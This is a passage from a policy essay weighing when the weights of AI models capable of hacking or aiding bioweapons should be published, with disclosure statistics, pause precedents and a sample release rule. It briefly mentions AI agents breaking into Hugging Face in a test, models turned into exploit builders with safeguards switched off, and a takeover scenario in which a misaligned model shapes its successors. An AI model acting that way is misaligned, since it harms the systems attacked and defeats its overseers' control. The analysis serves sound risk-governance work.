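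Published weights also let researchers work without the developer's permission. Ament and colleagues, for example, didn't have to ask Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 to build attacks on Firefox. They might have been able to do the same work with a hosted model, but only if its developer had agreed to switch off the safeguards. A developer may not welcome a study that makes its model look dangerous.

### Whether organizations act before they see a threat

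Research on software flaws offers a partial test of whether exposure makes organizations act. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) uses records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to estimate how public disclosure affects how quickly vendors patch. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and immediate disclosure made the patch arrive almost 29 days sooner. Vendors also fixed severe flaws faster than minor ones, and responded more slowly when CERT/CC wasn't handling the case.

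The effect may be less certain than it appears from those numbers. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed data from the same research group, covering flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched longer than privately reported ones. The blog's explanation is that finders tend to report the worst flaws privately and vendors fix those first.

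After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blog concluded that patches took about 35% longer when the report was private. The difference was about 90% for minor flaws but only 13% for severe ones, and the blog described the model as a poor fit. The published output also seems to contradict the blog's conclusion. It comes from a Cox model, in which a positive coefficient means patches came sooner, and the average effect of private reporting is positive. Unless the data code private reporting in reverse, vendors patched privately reported flaws faster. The reanalysis is therefore weak support for either side.

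Even if the 29 days are right, faster patching doesn't by itself justify immediate disclosure, because attackers learn about the flaw too. Suppose a vendor needs *T* days to patch a flaw that stays secret and *d* fewer days if it is public, and that attackers already know the flaw with probability *p*. Users then face informed attackers for an expected *pT* days under secrecy and *T* − *d* days under disclosure. Disclosure is better only if

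*p* > 1 − *d*/*T*

If *T* is 90 and *d* is 29, disclosure is better than secrecy only if attackers already know about the flaw in more than 68% of cases. The earlier studies of rediscovery estimated that outsiders find 6% to 20% of flaws within a year, which favors secrecy. For an AI capability, *p* rises towards 100% once another developer publishes an equivalent model, and from then on secrecy only slows the defenders. The comparison still overstates the case for disclosure, since it ignores the additional attackers who learn of the flaw.

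*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* treats the protected period before disclosure as a way to influence vendors, so a credible deadline can put pressure on them while the flaw is still secret. A model's release date can put similar pressure on an organization that knows what to fix and has the staff to fix it. It has less effect on volunteers such as curl's maintainers, who were already working at their limit.

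The record outside software is worse. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* describes a 2019 report from a body convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The report estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels had made recommendations since the 2009 influenza pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them.

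This supports the claim that warnings don't work, but according to the same essay, governments funded only a fraction of what was needed even after COVID, a catastrophe everyone could see. The essay suggests that voters reward spending on relief more than spending on preparation. If so, an early disaster may lead to emergency spending that soon ends.

Cybersecurity shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. *Cyber Security* (2026), a report by the law firm HSF Kramer, covers its survey of senior lawyers at leading Australian organizations. Of those surveyed, 59% thought it would take a cyber incident to get their organization to focus much more on managing data risks, and 62% had experienced an incident in their supply chain in the past year. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth had experienced a supply chain incident and still thought it would take an incident to change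 their organization's focus. They may have meant an attack on their own systems rather than a supplier's. Organizations also fail to fully fix most of the flaws that CISA lists as under attack, even though the listing makes the threat highly visible.

Some incidents change people's minds about the danger of AI without anyone having published dangerous weights. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, running on models the company controlled, broke into Hugging Face during a security test. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert and the writer Jasmine Sun discuss why this had more political effect than years of warnings about extinction. Sun thinks it mattered that the public was already angry about data centers.

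### Whether wide access finds more than a chosen group

Part of the argument for wide access is that it lets more people work on defenses. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, worries that restrictions make it harder for startups, companies outside the AI industry and independent researchers to develop new defenses. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says that keeping out malicious users may be part of the solution, but argues that the current restrictions are excessive and likely to harm security in the long run.

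The PHP2Shell flaws are a good example for this side, because the research firm Calif found them. Signs of the problem had been visible since 2024, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, but nobody had understood how serious it was. But Calif used OpenAI's hosted models, so its success supports giving more researchers access to hosted models, or giving them access sooner.

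A chosen group can also find many flaws. Bloomberg Opinion reports that Glasswing found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Maintainers were already overloaded, so more searchers would mainly have added to their backlog. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger also suggest that more people running the same model on the same programs would partly repeat each other's work.

Wide access probably helps most with software that no official partner uses or owns, such as a billing program that only a few hundred clinics run. A developer could measure this before release by giving the same hosted model and the same amount of computing power to its partners and to a random selection of outside applicants, then counting the serious flaws that only the outsiders found. Many such flaws would be a strong reason to admit more people, while few would suggest that defenders would lose little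 from restricted access.

### What early access can teach

Supporters of a readiness condition can reply that early access teaches defenders most of what they would learn from a release, without giving attackers the weights. The reply is good for some kinds of knowledge and weak for others:

| What defenders need to know | How they can learn it before release | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
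| Which flaws the model finds | They search with the hosted model | Flaws in software whose owners have no access |
| What it can do without safeguards | Vetted testers switch the safeguards off | Later training methods and tools |
| Whether managers will act | The developer demonstrates an attack and announces a date | Managers who respond only to losses |
| What criminals will do with it | The developer monitors public use | Criminals who avoid monitored services |

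The last row is the hardest to fill in because testers can find out what a model makes possible, but not which attacks criminals will consider worthwhile. For example, many people expected the PHP2Shell flaws to lead to mass break-ins, but few break-ins followed in the first weeks. According to Bloomberg Opinion, Google's threat researchers found that attackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026.

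Tests before release may therefore overstate the harm from hacking, and a certifier that relies on them could hold back a model that would have caused little damage. But the 0.2% figure doesn't show that an open release would be harmless, because it covers a period before GLM-5.3's weights were available and attackers need only a few well-chosen flaws.

### Waiting for a "first foreshock"

Scott Alexander accepts that open-weight models will cause harm but doesn't think safety advocates should try to restrict them in advance. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August, he starts from the premise that people hate preparing for disasters but are eager to act, or overreact, after the first one. He thinks campaigning for early action uses up goodwill and makes sense only when waiting for a "first foreshock", a smaller disaster before the big one, would be too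 late.

By this test, Alexander would act early against an AI takeover. A superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it expected to succeed, and the research needed to prevent a takeover could take years. He thinks that even if companies learn to make hosted models safe, open-weight models add only a limited amount to that danger, because the hosted models are about six months ahead and could help people prepare.

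He would wait in the case of hacking. Criminals may do billions of dollars of damage, but he expects governments to act long before the internet collapses. He would also wait on bioterrorism, though he finds it scarier. Of the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists, the median killed nobody, and agents such as anthrax and ricin are hard to use on a large scale. AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so he expects a small attack to alarm governments first.

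Alexander names the best counterargument himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between those two points. If people make *k* attempts a year at random times, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is

*P* = *e*^(−*kt*)

| Attempts per year | No warning in 6 months | No warning in 1 year | No warning in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 78% | 61% | 37% |
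| 1 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 4 | 14% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

The rates are illustrations, and only attempts that investigators notice and connect to AI count as warnings. If they recognize half of the attempts, one a year gives no more warning than one every two years would if they recognized them all. For hacking, *k* is so high that some warning is almost certain. For bioterrorism, Alexander's plan works only if attempts become much more common or AI improves slowly. He thinks AI will probably make attempts more common as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will get governments' attention.

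Alexander expects a foreshock to lead to a ban, but a ban can stop only later releases. People who downloaded the open-weight model that caused the foreshock would still have it. Waiting for such an attack is much safer with a hosted model, because its developer can then withdraw it.

Investigators also have to recognize a smaller attack as a warning of larger ones. A comment on Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, quotes a prediction that if someone deliberately used an open model to hack a company, even once, stronger open models would be severely restricted. The commenter thought such attacks were already happening. But reports on the criminal who broke into more than 100 companies that October didn't name the model, so the public couldn't learn anything about open weights from the case.

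### Lambert's "fine" and his second thoughts

Lambert was cautious when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he treated an open model of that kind as a harder case than earlier scares because digital infrastructure was already vulnerable. By October he was bolder, arguing that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. If Mythos had accidentally become open-weight in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden jump in risk.

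On October 30, after that month's wave of disclosures, Lambert publicly revisited the claim. He still largely stood by it, but he was nervous and stressed that he isn't a security expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability rather than a disaster.

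His comparison has a weakness, because defenders had more time to prepare for GLM-5.3 than they would have had for an open Mythos in April. By late August, Glasswing members had spent more than four months searching their software for flaws, and the public had known about the danger for just as long. Early access may partly explain the calm after GLM-5.3's release.

It probably doesn't explain all of the calm. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unfixed, so attackers had plenty of targets. Lambert gives another reason when he discusses the Firefox exploit, which is that an attacker with a working exploit still has to set up a website and get victims to visit it before anyone is harmed. The calm is good evidence against predictions of immediate collapse, but a couple of months is too short to rule out slower damage.

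### Why biology is different

In cybersecurity, defenders can often respond to the first attacks while the damage is still small. The fix for PHP2Shell, for example, came out within days of the first attempted attacks. Waiting for early harm before improving defenses is defensible when a response takes days and the victims can recover, but less so when the victim is a hospital that can neither patch its equipment nor switch it off.

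A pandemic gives defenders much less time to adapt. Amodei worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defense would take years even in the best case, for which his example is Operation Warp Speed, the US program to develop COVID vaccines. A fast-spreading virus could infect millions of people before a vaccine was ready, so even the first attack could be catastrophic.

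The claim that defenders need the model is also weaker for biology. Screening companies do need it to test their software, but governments can buy respirators and sequence wastewater without it. Governments mostly lack the money and political will, and releasing a dangerous model would be a poor way to generate these when even COVID did not. Delaying release is therefore easier to justify for biology than for hacking, although governments may waste the extra time.

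A general-purpose model may have both hacking skills and dangerous biological skills, and publishing its weights releases both. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. If such methods let a developer leave out the biological skills, it could release the rest of the model under the looser standard that suits hacking.

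In biology, warnings can also come without an outbreak. Alexander mentions suspects whom police caught before they released anything, and the new US screening policy should add reports of flagged DNA orders. If investigators routinely checked which AI model, if any, the people in these cases had used, governments could learn from failed attempts.

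## Preventing an indefinite veto

A developer that agrees to wait for society's defenses may never get to release its model. Marks noted in 2023 that the companies responsible for a defense could put it off forever. The wait could also become permanent even if everyone does their part, because no defense is ever complete and a certifier who wants to refuse can always point to a remaining gap. For example, about 9% of the cases in Qualys's data stay open indefinitely, and there may always be a DNA supplier somewhere that doesn't screen its orders.

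Anthropic made a similar complaint in June 2026, when the US government restricted its hosted models. According to The Next Web, the company warned that the precedent could "halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

New threats can also restart the test. Suppose that testers find *n* new threats a year at random times, and that defenders need *T* years to deal with each one but can work on several at once. The chance that no threat is outstanding on a given day is

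*P* = *e*^(−*nT*)

If two new threats appear each year and each takes six months to defend against, defenders are ready for every known threat on about 37% of days, so the developer would be able to release the model fairly soon. If each defense takes three years, they are ready on about one day in 400. Requiring a finished defense against every known threat then comes close to a ban, even if that isn't the intent.

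The certifier has more to fear from approving a release than from refusing one. If criminals use the model to shut down a hospital, people will ask who signed the certificate, whereas a clinic that could have run the model on its own computers may never find out what it missed if the weights stay private.

Officials are sometimes blamed for delay. Within four days of the June ban on Anthropic's models, researchers and leaders from companies including Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom had signed an open letter calling the ban "dangerous", according to The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026). But the ban took away models that defenders were already using, and people are less likely to organize a protest over a model they have never had.

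Companies that sell hosted models also gain from waiting, because it keeps a free competitor off the market. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, finds it easy to explain OpenAI's and Anthropic's opposition this way. The explanation only partly fits the companies' behavior. Google and OpenAI signed the July letter in support of open weights, although both sell mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted. Anthropic didn't sign, but Amodei rejected the accusation that it wanted a ban to protect its business.

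Open-weight developers can also profit from a delay. Z.ai sold access to GLM-5.3 for two weeks before anyone else could host it, and a longer delay would have extended that monopoly.

A permanent veto would also create security risks. The July letter's signatories warn, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that depending on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", because attackers can breach those models and outsiders can't always tell when they fail.

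### When the date arrives and the defenses are missing

One reader who replied to Marks's post in 2023 worried about the opposite outcome, that models would be released before defenses were ready. The reader argued that people badly want to publish models, so somebody will write a plan for protecting the world and claim that it is good enough. In the reader's example, a biodefense program is supposed to take four years. The defenses clearly aren't in place by then, but the developer pushes for release anyway.

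The commenter also objected to treating the open-weight lag as a period of preparation. If the lag is two years, society gets two years to prepare for each dangerous capability, whether or not that is enough time. For some capabilities, the only good defense might be one that people don't want, such as monitoring the entire internet for signs of bioweapons work.

A vague test makes both a sham plan and a permanent veto more likely, because an eager developer can always call a defense adequate and a cautious certifier can always call it inadequate. A stricter test lowers the risk of a sham plan but raises the risk of a permanent veto. The rule also has to specify what happens if the defenses still fail the test when time runs out.

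### A fixed period, a red line or no delay

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on open-source AI*, favored a fixed period before a model's weights are released. He took the idea from Marks but thought red tape and special interests could easily stall an open-ended process. During the period, people could build the model into their defenses, perhaps through a hosted version.

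He wanted to require this period only if open models seemed likely to catch up with closed ones. At the time, he thought they were a year or two behind, which was about the lag he wanted. In 2026, AISI measured a lag of only four to seven months for hacking, which weakens his reason for not requiring the period yet.

A fixed period prevents the certifier from delaying a release forever, but it doesn't help if an essential defense is still missing when the period ends. Ngo himself expects attackers to gain a large advantage in the long run, because people can strengthen their infrastructure much more easily than their bodies.

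In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose settling the most dangerous cases in advance through an international agreement not to publish the weights of models above certain capability levels, such as that of an expert virologist. They support widely sharing technologies that help defenders more than attackers, but they think attackers have the advantage in biology because a virus spreads by itself while scientists are still looking for a cure.

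They also doubt that defenses against weapons of mass destruction will always catch up. They cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US program to intercept nuclear missiles, which never produced a reliable defense despite heavy spending. Virologists with a legitimate need could still use the restricted skills through a hosted model after proving their identity.

Toner objected that the restrictions Hendrycks and colleagues proposed would be permanent. They do write that keeping AI from terrorists is "not a permanent solution" and gives governments time to build resilience, but they don't specify when countries should lift the ban on publishing weights.

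Governments that agreed to a ban could also disagree about which models it covers, or whether it covers any. Some models already do better than experts on written virology tests, so a limit based on test scores might cover models that are already public. If the limit depended on how much a model helps beginners in a laboratory, the one randomized trial would not justify a ban, because it found no clear effect.

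*Beware delaying public deployment*, a note from AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues against most delays. The author's main worry is that an AI system will take over or help a small group do so. Companies use their newest models internally to build the next ones, so a model with harmful goals could shape its successors before the public sees any of them. Delaying public release doesn't prevent this, and it leaves outsiders less able to understand what is coming and limits the best AI to fewer people. The author therefore recommends delaying public deployment only if the company also slows its development and internal use of AI.

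The author accepts that once models pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse, delaying their release probably makes people safer in the short term. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because wide access helps more defenders learn about the risk. A long delay can also end in a sudden jump in capability that society hasn't prepared for.

Most of this argument concerns access to a model rather than possession of its weights, so a developer can meet much of it by offering the public a hosted version and keeping the weights private. The author also thinks that refusing dangerous requests can reduce biological misuse without much harm to defenders. Such refusals work only on a hosted model. The note therefore supports early public access more strongly than early publication of weights, although hosted access still leaves the developer in control.

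### How earlier pauses ended

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let software vendors decide when to publish flaws. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Project Zero then introduced a 90-day deadline, and by July 2025 vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time.

Google added the 14-day extension in 2015, after publishing flaws that Apple and Microsoft hadn't fixed in time, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported. Of the 1,927 flaws covered since that change, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension, and Google published the remaining 60 without a fix. It has made only ten exceptions to its rules. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, which it kept secret for 216 days.

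Google Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that attackers gain little, because they usually need other flaws and a lot of skilled work to build an attack. That argument is weaker now that GLM-5.3 can turn public information into attacks on Firefox. Publishing a model's weights also gives attackers far more than publishing one flaw does, so a missed deadline could do much more damage.

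In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. They wanted time for an international conference to assess the danger. Everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California and decided, over some objections, that the work could resume under strict guidelines. Berg recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that the conference had little data to work with.

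The scientists could end the moratorium because they had a way to contain the risk. NIH, the US medical research agency, issued guidelines in July 1976 that matched the precautions to the type of experiment. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

Containment also made it possible to study the danger, which, according to *Trust in Science*, required doing some of the experiments that people wanted to stop. Within a few years, experience showed that the danger was minimal.

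A developer can contain a model in a similar way while hosting it, and testers can learn about the danger during that time, but the containment ends when the developer publishes the weights. Economic interests also shape the dispute over open weights, and Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for such disputes. The scientists at Asilomar wanted their own research to continue, so they had a reason to agree quickly.

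The US pause on gain-of-function funding lasted much longer. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding some research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to catch. When the pause ended 38 months later, Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on ‘gain-of-function’ studies* noted that it was supposed to be temporary.

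A federal advisory board commissioned a 1,000-page assessment and finished its recommendations in June 2016, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. The government took another 18 months to produce a six-page framework for reviewing proposals, and NIH lifted the pause the day it came out, December 19, 2017. Almost half of the pause came after the board had finished its work, which supports Ngo's worry about red tape.

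The framework was the condition for lifting the pause on federal funding for pathogen research, according to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017). Nobody had shown that the research was safe when the pause ended. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University told CIDRAP that he would have liked to see whether the framework worked before the pause was lifted.

Marc Lipsitch of Harvard found a weakness in one of its eight criteria, which requires that no safer method could answer the research question equally well. Researchers can always meet this criterion by asking a question so narrow that only the dangerous experiment can answer it. A developer that writes its own readiness test could similarly tailor the test to ensure that it passes.

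| Pause | Length | What ended it | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero's secrecy about a flaw | 90 days, or up to 120 if there is a fix | A date set in advance | A fix, for 4.5% of flaws |
| Recombinant DNA experiments | About seven months | Agreement on how to contain the risk | Data on the danger |
| Gain-of-function funding | 38 months | A new review procedure | Evidence that the procedure worked |

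None of these pauses ended because someone proved the danger was gone. The two short ones each had either a set date or a conference that was partly meant to decide whether the work could resume. A readiness condition needs a similar date or meeting, and a separate decision for cases where many people could die because a defense is missing.

### A sample rule with an end date

A rule like this could work as follows. The 90-day and 60-day periods are examples, and the certifier would be independent of the developer.

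1. On day 0, the developer announces the planned release and gives defenders a hosted version of the model. The certifier publishes a list of the defenses needed, with a passing value and a named owner for each. The owner must have agreed to do the work and have the money for it.
2. On day 90, the certifier reports which defenses have passed. If all of them have, the developer may publish the weights.
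3. If a defense has failed, its owner can get one extension of 60 days by publishing evidence that the work will be finished by day 150.
4. If any defense is still missing after that, or if nobody qualifies for an extension, the readiness test ends. The developer may publish the weights unless a government body decides within 14 days to withhold them on other grounds.

The announcement can work like the early notices that Willis introduced at Project Zero, and the extension like the team's 14 extra days.

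In the last step, the government body would weigh the harm the model could do under existing defenses against the benefits of publishing it, whether or not those defenses were finished. It would also check whether an equivalent model was already public. The body would have to publish its reasons, and its decision would expire after a year unless it voted to renew it. Companies that sell competing models should have no vote.

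The rule makes it harder to delay a release indefinitely because the list of defenses doesn't change after day 0. If testers discover a new threat on day 80, the government body can consider it, but the clock doesn't restart. The rule also makes a sham plan harder because the certifier publishes a list of what is missing. A developer could still release a model before defenses were adequate, but it couldn't claim that society was ready.

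### The rule applied to hacking

Suppose a model can find serious flaws in hospital software. As in the earlier example, defenders need 60 days to find and fix the flaws and 19 days to ship the fixes. Hospitals then install them at the pace in Qualys's data. The passing value is 80%, but on day 90 only about 35% have installed the fixes. The software makers can show that every fix has shipped and that hospitals are installing them at the expected pace, so they get the extension. By day 150, about 87% have installed the fixes, and the developer may publish the weights.

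If another developer publishes an equivalent model on day 40, the rule no longer works, and the waiting developer should be free to publish without waiting out the remaining 110 days. Defenders would still need to finish the work, so the certifier should keep reporting on the missing defenses.

The rule also fails when an owner can't do the work. Curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, a pause that would have used up a third of the 90 days. The rule can't force volunteers to take part, so the certifier would need to find a paid substitute before the 90 days begin. If nobody accepts the job, the certifier should list that defense as missing on day 0 rather than postpone the start. Otherwise, the search for an owner could delay it indefinitely.

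The starting date also matters a great deal. If the clock had started when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model, day 150 would have fallen on January 11, 2027. Counting from April 7, when the first Glasswing members began using Mythos Preview, it would have been September 4, a week after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

Giving developers credit for such earlier access would avoid making defenders' preparation time longer than necessary. The credit would be fair only if the two models have similar skills, which is uncertain for GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. It would also be fair only for defenses whose owners had access, and many hospital software suppliers did not have it.

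### The rule applied to a virus

Now suppose a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. The certifier's list includes a legal duty for DNA suppliers to screen orders, a national network for detecting new viruses in wastewater, and respirators for essential workers. None of these will be finished by day 90. Even the new US screening policy needs about 340 days to take full effect.

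Builders of biological defenses cannot honestly promise to finish by day 150, so they do not qualify for the extension. The rule therefore gives extra time to software makers who are nearly done, but not to those who need it most. Allowing more extensions would hardly help, because a wastewater network that takes three years would need 17 of them. Each time, opponents of the release could delay it again, and supporters could claim that the network was good enough.

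The decision would instead go to the government body soon after day 90. For a model that could help start a pandemic, Hendrycks and colleagues have the better argument, and the body should withhold the weights. The developer could keep offering the hosted version with its biological safeguards on, which would preserve many of the benefits that the AI Futures author wants from public access. It could also try to remove the dangerous skills and submit the changed model as a new release.

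A yearly vote might still become a permanent veto, because officials would have the same reasons as the certifier to fear approving a release. The body could reduce this risk by publishing the conditions that would change its decision, such as screening by every DNA supplier in the largest markets and a red team's failure to buy dangerous DNA. Each year it would also report how much of this work governments had done and what losses the delay had caused.

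A deadline would not solve the problem if governments had done nothing by the time it passed. When a software company ignores a flaw, Google can publish it, and the embarrassment gives other companies a reason to fix theirs faster. But publishing the weights of a model that helps people make viruses would mainly harm the public, not the government that failed to act. The body would have to keep withholding the weights, even though the developer had done everything the rule required.
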